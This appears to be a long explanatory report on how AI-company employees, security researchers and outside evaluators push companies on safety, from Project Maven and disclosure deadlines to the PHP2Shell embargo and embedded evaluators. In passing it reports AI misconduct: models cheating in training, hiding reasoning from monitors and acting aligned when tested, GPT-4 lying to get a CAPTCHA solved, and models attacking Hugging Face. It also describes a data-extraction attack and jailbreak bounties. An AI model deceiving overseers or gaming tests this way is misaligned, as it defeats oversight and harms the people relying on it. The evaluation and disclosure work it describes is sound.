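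OpenAI may have gone through something similar. By August 2024, nearly half of its staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left within a few months, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague quoted in Fortune (2024). These departures left fewer people inside the company to object to later decisions.

Hirschman also saw that people may find it harder to leave an organisation as it becomes more dangerous, because they will suffer the harm whether they stay or go and may think things would get worse without them. He had in mind American officials who disliked the Vietnam War but did not resign.

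AI researchers have more power than most employees because very few people can do their jobs. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for the best of them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. Staff also know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as how an unreleased model behaves in tests.

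This power has limits. A company loses little when someone it can quickly replace quits. Much of a researcher's pay comes as shares that she receives only if she stays for a set time, so leaving early can be very expensive. She may also have signed a secrecy agreement that bars her from telling anyone what she knows after she leaves.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Most of Google's staff learned about it in early 2018. About 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. Nine engineers also refused to build a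 security feature that Google needed for more sensitive military work.

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. Days later Pichai published AI principles that included a promise not to develop weapons. The promise was narrower than what the staff had asked for, because Google said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

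Maven was worth at least $9 million to Google, whose parent company had revenue of about $111 billion the year before. Google gave up more than that, since executives had hoped Maven would lead to much bigger contracts. That October Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some of the required security certifications and might well have lost.

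The military kept using AI on drone video after the protest because other companies took over the work. Google deleted its promise on weapons in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and another senior executive explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

Google's staff had lost much of their leverage by then, because they had good reason to expect that the company could do without them. It had laid off about 12,000 people in 2023. In April 2024 it fired about 50 more after protests, including sit-ins at its offices, against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

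Military work set off protests again in early 2026, when more than 600 people at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter about the Pentagon's use of AI. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reports that Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised his employer for letting the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". He called the restrictions OpenAI had added "window dressing".

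The Maven campaign is evidence that staff protest can work, but it provides little evidence about the influence of the AI safety community, because most of the protesters were objecting to war rather than worried about losing control of AI.

### The promise never to criticise OpenAI

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal the promise, so only people who refused could speak freely about the terms and warn their colleagues. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

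Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported the terms on 17 May, the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced they were leaving. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such a provision. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former staff that it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise.

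OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's earned shares, so dropping the threat cost it no money. But it lost a way to keep critics quiet, and former employees have criticised it freely since. The change also spread to a competitor, Anthropic. In July 2024, after a question on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism and promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. It was responding to disapproval from people in its field rather than to a legal requirement, as one would expect if a professional norm was forming.

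The AI safety community deserves much of the credit, since Kokotajlo belonged to it and his refusal was expensive. The press deserves the rest, because OpenAI backed down only after Piper's story appeared.

### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection if they spoke up about serious risks. Only seven gave their names, according to the South China Morning Post, and none of them still worked at OpenAI. The NZ Herald reported that Sutskever and Leike did not sign.

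The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report something illegal and much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who made confidential information public after that process had failed.

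The last request was by far the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let each employee decide when to publish the company's secrets. An anonymous hotline is a much smaller concession, and OpenAI said it already had one.

Lawmakers have since granted some of what the signers wanted. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish or silence certain employees who tell the authorities about a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously through an internal channel and update them each month on their report. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

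These protections will remain even if a company's attitude changes, but they are narrow. SB 53's main protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. The law also protects reports to officials and managers but not to newspapers, although a newspaper story led OpenAI to change its exit agreements.

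### The July 2026 petition

On 28 July 2026, a week after news of the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Like the atomic scientists who petitioned President Truman in 1945, they addressed the government rather than their employers.

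The 1,134 AI staff who petitioned the US wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They did not specify when a slowdown should happen or who would enforce it.

The signers included Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that each person had to confirm their job with a company email address or other proof, such as a photograph of a staff badge. About 267 of the first signers, almost a quarter, hid their names from the public, even though several of their bosses had signed openly.

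Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a count from that evening which compares signatures with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind (signatures include other Google staff) | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

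These shares are rough. Huxiu estimated that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's staff had signed, which implies a much smaller workforce than LinkedIn shows. Support was probably higher among researchers than these shares suggest, because the staff totals also include people in sales, law and other jobs. Even at the company whose chief executive signed, most employees did not.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition at once. Altman later said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios (2026) reported. Workers usually petition for something their employers do not want to give. This petition asked for work that would fall to the government, so the two companies gave up almost nothing by endorsing it.

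Signing was probably harder at Meta. On the day the petition came out, Mark Zuckerberg published an article in The Wall Street Journal objecting to AI developers who talk about doom. He argued that it was dangerous to believe AI could be safe only if very few people controlled it. About 60 Meta employees signed anyway, including the company's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Elon Musk's xAI was the only leading company missing from the list.

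Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the petition's wording far too soft. He pointed out that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the petition understated the danger but thought stronger wording would have drawn fewer signatures. The signers' comments support him, because they show that people with opposing views signed the same text, which they could do only because it committed them to so little. One OpenAI researcher wrote that the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development, while another wrote that he was not in favour of stopping.

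The petition was still useful because it made it safer for employees to say something stronger later. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another AI company, wrote that he had signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. In Granovetter's model, people hold back because they cannot see enough others joining in. A researcher who had privately worried about the pace of AI could now find the names of hundreds of colleagues who felt the same, along with that of her company's chief scientist.

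### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last few months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives".

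According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed nobody else would act as responsibly. This is close to the trap Hirschman described, in which people stay because they expect something worse if they go. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but he did not accuse either of faking it, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

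Several people had already left AI companies with similar warnings. Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in 2024 got about 6 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril, and about a million people saw it. Coxon was less senior than Leike, yet his announcement passed 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

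Coxon's exit stood out because of the response from colleagues who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

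Companies can usually dismiss a departing employee's criticism as bitter or badly informed, but that is much harder when the person in charge of the work agrees with it and stays in the job. Coxon's exit prompted people inside to speak up, whereas Hirschman treated exit as removing a voice from an organisation. The 10% figure is only Hubinger's personal estimate, and nobody has a good way to measure such a risk.

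The endorsements may not explain why the story spread so far. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he thinks the Hugging Face attack and AI's advances in mathematics had made the public more willing to listen than it was to earlier warnings. Both explanations are plausible, and that summer's events may also have influenced the colleagues who backed Coxon.

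Others suspected a campaign. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AI researcher, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had worried about AI destroying humanity before he joined either company, and that a network of effective altruists helped him plan the announcement. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, notes that The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, so he had clearly arranged some coverage in advance. If Goertzel is right, Coxon was not an ordinary programmer who suddenly became alarmed at work, and the AI safety community deserves more credit for the effect of his resignation. Either way, he gave up his first Anthropic shares by leaving about two months before he would have received them.

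Politicians reacted within two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, which he had already been working on. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Amodei published his call to slow the frontier on 12 September and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had written that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which would be enormously expensive for Anthropic, while Amodei wanted training to continue more slowly. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was fair in September, but two months later Anthropic delayed its next training run. Coxon probably did not cause the essay. Amodei gave other reasons for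 writing it, and several other chief executives responded so quickly that he had probably been preparing it for some time.

### What OpenAI's researchers won

By October 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. OpenAI had also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped to move the company away from fighting regulation.

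Brockman's decision saved him money but reduced his political influence. Supporting the audit bill was a bigger concession, because a law can bind a company even after its leaders change their minds. But it is hard to tell how much of this the staff caused. OpenAI attributed its positions to how fast its technology was advancing, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a public backlash. A company that expects regulation anyway also has good reason to support the version it dislikes least.

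Management also showed that it would not put up with everything. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information.

### The disputes of November 2026

In November the arguments moved from politics to the models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would put profit first, and several thought their leaders no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

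The sources described models that cheat to score better in training, and that hide or misstate their reasoning to the people monitoring them. Because the sources spoke anonymously, it is impossible to tell how many of their colleagues agree. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had made a related point under his own name in September. He warned that models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and so will seem aligned even when they are not (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*).

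Some people at the companies want to keep the strongest models for internal use. A company that did this would lose the revenue from selling access to the models, but could still use them in its research. Much of the danger would remain, since one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had never been released. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same objection to Mills, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited its delay in training a new model. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

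Other employees think the companies should stop training new models. No frontier company has agreed to that, and one that stopped alone would probably lose its place at the frontier. In 2023 OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision within five days because nearly all of them threatened to leave together, but the signers of the July petition made no such threat. Anyone organising a walkout over training would first have to win over colleagues who believe the safety problems can be fixed while training continues.

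## Security researchers: publishing software flaws on a deadline

Most security researchers who find a dangerous flaw in a program now tell its maker privately. Many also set a date, often 90 days away, on which they will publish the details whether or not a fix is ready. In the 1990s, many makers ignored such reports, and some later threatened to sue the people who sent them. Researchers made the deadline a professional norm before any law required it, and the evidence suggests the threat of publication makes companies fix flaws faster. But the norm also puts a heavy load on the small teams that maintain much of the world's free software. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines because AI had made flaws much quicker to find and exploit.

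### Ignored reports and public lists

In 1988 a program called the Morris worm spread through flaws in Unix software and disabled thousands of computers. The US Defense Department responded by funding CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports of flaws. CERT passed each report to the software's maker and generally said nothing publicly until a fix was available. Makers had little reason to hurry, since repairs took engineers away from new products and customers could not complain about flaws they didn't know about. Meanwhile, intruders traded the same flaws among themselves.

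In November 1993 Scott Chasin started a mailing list called Bugtraq, where people could post everything they knew about a software flaw. Posts often included an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to break in. This practice became known as full disclosure. Administrators who read a post could test their own machines, switch off the vulnerable part and demand a fix from the maker, but criminals could read the list too.

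Some makers responded with legal threats or lawsuits. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard sent a letter threatening a small research group called SnoSoft under a copyright law, after someone connected to the group posted an exploit for HP's version of Unix. HP backed down within days of the letter becoming public. In 2005 Cisco sued Michael Lynn, who had resigned from his job to give a conference talk on a flaw in Cisco's routers. Workers had already torn his slides out of the conference books.

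### Whether publishing helps attackers

Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, attacked full disclosure in an October 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. He blamed researchers who published exploits for helping people write that year's worms, one of which, Code Red, had infected about 359,000 computers in a day. Defenders of full disclosure replied that attackers would find flaws anyway, and that makers fixed only the flaws customers could see. Code Red partly supports both sides. Its victims were exposed because they had not installed a fix Microsoft had released a month earlier, but published details may have made the worm easier to write.

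Better evidence came from decoy computers that researchers had set up to attract attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks spiked when a maker released a fix for a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined. Attackers can compare the repaired program with the old one to see what changed. Releasing a fix therefore reveals the flaw, so users need to install the fix quickly.

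The compromise was to tell the software's maker about a flaw first and publish it later. In 2000 a researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy circulated a policy that gave makers five working days to respond. Later that year CERT said it would normally publish flaws 45 days after they were reported, whether or not the maker had fixed them. The practice became known as responsible disclosure. Many people later switched to "coordinated disclosure" because "responsible" implied that anyone who disclosed flaws differently was irresponsible.

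The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns people who run free software projects not to add a fix to any public copy of the code before the release date. A public note reading "fix SQL injection in login handler" would be enough to reveal the flaw.

### Ninety days at Project Zero

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including its rivals' products. One of its early reports to Microsoft concerned a flaw that let an ordinary user of a Windows computer gain an administrator's powers:

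- **Day 0 (13 October 2014):** Project Zero sent Microsoft the details privately and started the 90-day clock.
- **November:** Microsoft said it planned a fix for February and asked whether that would be a problem. Project Zero replied that the deadline was the same for every maker and could not move.
- **December:** Microsoft said it now expected to release the fix in January.
- **Day 90 (11 January 2015):** Project Zero published the flaw.
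- **Day 92 (13 January):** Microsoft released the fix on its usual monthly date.

Microsoft complained that Google's decision to publish the flaw two days before the fix felt like a "gotcha" at its customers' expense. The complaint had merit, since waiting two more days would have protected them. But Microsoft had brought its fix forward by a month, apparently because of the deadline. Google soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for software makers that had already scheduled a fix.

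Project Zero has adjusted the rule several times since. According to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, the team could once publish as soon as a maker fixed a flaw. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days by default, which gave users time to install the fix. In July 2025, as Willis (2025) explained, it also began naming the affected maker and product within about a week of each report. These announcements don't describe the flaw, but they let customers know that the 90-day period has started.

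### A shorter secret for Linux

Free software needs a different arrangement because many organisations have to act at once. A project such as PHP, a programming language for websites, publishes source code, and distributors such as Debian and Red Hat package it for people to install. If one distributor releases a fix early, attackers can study it while other distributors' users are still exposed.

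Linux distributors share reports of security flaws on a private mailing list. A researcher sends the details and proposes a date, the members prepare and test their packages, and everyone publishes together. The agreed silence before that date, called an embargo, can last at most 14 days and preferably fewer than seven. The person who reported the flaw must then post it publicly. The limit is short because every additional person who knows the secret might leak it. A large company repairing its own product has to trust fewer people, so keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is safer there.

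### Why the norm held without a law

Anyone can buy a program, examine it at home and publish what they find without persuading any colleagues. This gave security researchers a power that most AI company employees lack. The most capable AI models run on their makers' servers, so outsiders can send them prompts but cannot inspect their inner workings, and employees who know more have often signed secrecy agreements.

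The threat to publish works only if courts allow publication. In 2013 Volkswagen won an English injunction against academics who had found a weakness in the chips that stop thieves from starting cars. Their paper came out in 2015 with one sentence removed, after a two-year delay that software makers facing Project Zero did not get.

A fixed deadline also protected researchers from accusations of favouritism, which was important for Project Zero, a Google team that reports flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's products. A maker that gets one extension will ask for another, and so will its competitors. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records only five exceptions in 12 years.

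Customers also pressed software companies to improve security. After two worms struck Microsoft's web server in 2001, the advisory firm Gartner told affected businesses to look for alternatives. Four months later, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. Telang and Wattal found in 2007 that a software company's shares fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its products, and by more if no fix was available.

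### How much faster makers fix flaws

The best evidence that disclosure changed software makers' behaviour comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). Arora and three colleagues used records from CERT and a public database to compare public flaws with those that were still secret. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix if the flaw was public.

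That is a large effect. If makers had a 1% chance each day of releasing a fix for a secret flaw, half of such flaws would still be unfixed after 68 days. If the daily chance were 2.5% for public flaws, half would be fixed by day 28. The comparison is not a randomised experiment, and flaws that become public may differ from those that stay secret, but this evidence is stronger than what exists for most groups that have tried to change a profession.

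Project Zero's own figures also show makers fixing flaws faster. When it began, some makers took more than six months to fix a flaw. By the start of 2020, makers were fixing 97.7% of flaws within the deadline. The average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, when only one flaw remained unfixed after both its deadline and the grace period. Project Zero mostly reports to large companies that can afford security teams, and those companies had other reasons to improve, so the deadline does not explain all of the improvement.

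Software makers and researchers have adopted the norm even though it requires sacrifices from both. Makers spend money on faster repairs, and researchers postpone publishing their best work. Some researchers also turn down large sums from brokers who buy unreported flaws for governments. The norm survived pressure from Microsoft, and the comparison by Arora and colleagues suggests that makers would have repaired flaws more slowly without it.

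### Bounties, safe harbour and law

Companies that had once threatened researchers began to pay them for reporting flaws, through payments called bug bounties. Netscape offered cash for flaws in its browser in 1995, Google started a large programme in 2010, and Microsoft followed in 2013. Bounties give researchers an income and companies a reason to welcome reports, but many programmes require researchers to keep quiet until the company agrees to publication. Researchers who accept these terms can no longer threaten to publish on their own, which is what had made companies listen to them.

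Uber used its bounty programme to keep a data breach secret. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million of its customers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through the programme and had them sign secrecy agreements. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing an investigation and concealing a crime.

Researchers also wanted a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who test software in good faith and follow set rules. American officials created a security research exemption to the copyright law HP had cited, and in 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith research. That policy does not bind state prosecutors or companies that want to sue. AI researchers have since asked for a similar safe harbour for people who test models.

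Formal rules followed the norm. Since 2014, an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, has described how makers should receive reports and announce flaws. In 2020 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies and to promise not to pursue legal action against good-faith researchers. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, starting in September 2026, and to have a coordinated disclosure policy from December 2027.

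A law can also take away researchers' power over software makers. China's 2021 rules require makers to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours and generally forbid researchers to publish before a fix is ready, so a maker there has much less to fear from missing a researcher's deadline.

### Volunteers carry the load

Researchers who set a deadline assume that the software's developers have time to meet it. In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. Attackers could use it to read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Google and a Finnish company had found the flaw independently within days of each other, so OpenSSL's developers feared that others knew too and published early. Technology companies then pledged millions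 of dollars to support projects like OpenSSL.

The money did not reach everyone. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than expected. He traced the delay to xz, a small compression tool, and found a back door hidden in it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of xz's single, overworked maintainer and had gained the right to publish new versions. Coordinated disclosure has no good way to handle a flaw planted by a maintainer. Freund warned Linux distributors but not the xz project, since the person reading his report might have been the attacker.

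AI has added to the work of handling flaw reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written by AI. Genuine findings have also increased. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that an AI system built by the security company Mandiant found more than 100 critical flaws in two days during one investigation.

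### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP tried to coordinate a fix for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server. About 70% of websites whose programming language is known use PHP (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*).

A PHP developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that every proposed repair had a serious drawback, such as breaking older programs or making servers easier to crash. The security team worked by consensus, as Quaker meetings did, and work on the repair stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay "a structural failure". The team knew of no way to exploit the flaw, and because it had found the flaw itself,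 no outside researcher was holding it to a deadline.

That changed on 11 August 2026, when the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. The foundation's developers dropped other work. Close to 100 vendors eventually joined the embargo, according to a board member quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how some vendors, such as Cloudflare, prepared filters to protect sites that would be slow to update.

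The flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned release on 22 October, when someone posted their reference numbers on a public forum. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the maintainers brought the release forward by only one day because distributors were still packaging the fix. That evening, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The next morning, the software supplier Chainguard released repaired versions more than six hours before everyone else.

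Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other companies had confirmed attacks. He also said that his staff had found the flaw in one night by giving an AI model a basic prompt, after a hint that something was coming in PHP. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that people had only been probing for a way in. Later evidence partly supports Lorenc. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, and Amazon reported some exploitation before the embargo ended. But Chainguard's release also let attackers study the fix while most users had none to install.

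Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline as the fix came out. The feared wave of break-ins did not follow at first. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits this to the embargo and to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The danger will last a long time, since about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a fix, according to an estimate by Cisco's researchers cited by Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

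### Shorter deadlines

Three weeks later, Project Zero changed its rule. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that the team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year. Since 2021 it had waited an extra 30 days after a timely fix before publishing details, so that users could update. Attackers can now work out the flaw from the fix almost immediately, so the wait gave users a false sense of safety. Project Zero now publishes on a fixed day whatever the maker does, and that day will come sooner:

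| What the maker does | Details published under the 2021 rule | Since November 2026 | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a fix on day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the fix |
| Releases a fix on day 90 | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |
| Releases no fix | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a sharper cut in the disclosure deadline on 16 November, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the new limits start in 2027 and were shortened because other people using AI are now more likely to find the same flaw.

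The PHP case shows why they are worried, since Calif and OpenAI reported the same flaw on the same day. It also shows the risk of a shorter deadline. The fix came out 71 days after Calif's report, even though paid developers had made it their top priority. A 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September, eight days before OpenAI reported further ways to attack the flaw. AI helps PHP's team sort reports, but a person still works on every repair.

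Both companies allow exceptions to their deadlines. Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy lets it wait longer when a maintainer is making progress, and commits it to sending no more reports than maintainers can handle. Project Zero can make an exception when publishing would probably cause enormous harm. Small projects will need that flexibility, but if extensions become routine, software makers will go back to asking for more time, as they did before researchers set fixed deadlines.

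## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test an AI company's models or safety claims. They need the company's permission to examine an unreleased model. For several years, companies let evaluators test new models briefly before release and usually controlled what the public learned. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has since done much of what it promised, while OpenAI has started with a far narrower arrangement.

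### What evaluators check

Some evaluators test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon. Others test whether it deceives people, or how easily users can get past its safeguards. Evaluators have also begun to examine the companies themselves, for example by checking whether a company monitors all the AI agents its own staff use.

Apollo Research, which specialises in studying deceptive behaviour by AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model misses too much. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by sabotaging its successor's training. The danger also depends on how the company supervises the model, which testing the model cannot show. Models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

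Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the checks for deception and sabotage that Apollo ran on GPT-5.6 Sol for a document OpenAI published on 9 July 2026. That month, news broke that Sol and an unreleased model had attacked Hugging Face. Apollo thinks tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

More tests of the same kind would not help much, and neither would more evaluators if the company can block their reports. Suppose ten evaluators examine a company and three find serious problems. The company may block those three reports, so the public sees only the seven favourable ones. Ten more evaluators would add favourable reports, but the public still would not learn about the problems. The public would learn more from one evaluator who can read internal records and publish freely than from all twenty.

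### System cards and tests before release

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and known problems and how it was tested. The system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, included work by ARC Evals, the non-profit that later became METR, which tested whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and gather resources without help. They could not, but in one exercise the model claimed to have poor eyesight to get an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. ARC Evals did not get to test the final version.

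Outside testing has since become routine at OpenAI. *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes assessments of GPT-5 that covered subjects including deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory experiments. But OpenAI still writes the system card. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Dario Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

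Pre-release tests still follow this pattern. In September, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 by sending it prompts through an API, as customers' programs do (METR, 2026). Anthropic also answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a researcher. METR then drafted a summary for the system card, which Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text.

METR had already tried a broader assessment that year, covering whole companies and not just products about to go on sale. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. The companies still decided which private information METR could publish.

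### Researchers without an invitation

Uninvited researchers must use a company's public product, and they risk breaking its terms of service. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues warned that people who tested models for harmful behaviour could lose their accounts or be sued. The group asked companies for a safe harbour like the one security researchers had sought, with an added promise not to close testers' accounts, because testers need them to reach the models.

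The next year, Longpre and a larger group proposed a system for reporting flaws. Researchers would use a standard form, companies would accept reports of any kind of harmful behaviour, and a shared centre would pass each report to every developer it might affect. AI models are alike enough that a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on a rival's model too. Flaws in other software are usually limited to one company's program, so its makers rarely need to share reports this widely.

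Researchers had already used computer security's disclosure method at least once. In 2023 a team found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a single word forever, eventually printed pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

Companies have also offered bounties for model flaws. OpenAI's first bounty programme, in 2023, excluded prompts that made a model say something harmful. In 2025 the company offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. As in many software bounties, participants had to agree to secrecy.

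### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei thought any agreement to slow down would depend on such evaluators, because rivals would need someone to confirm that each was complying. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot remove them.

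Sam Altman matched the promise the same day. He said OpenAI would give evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

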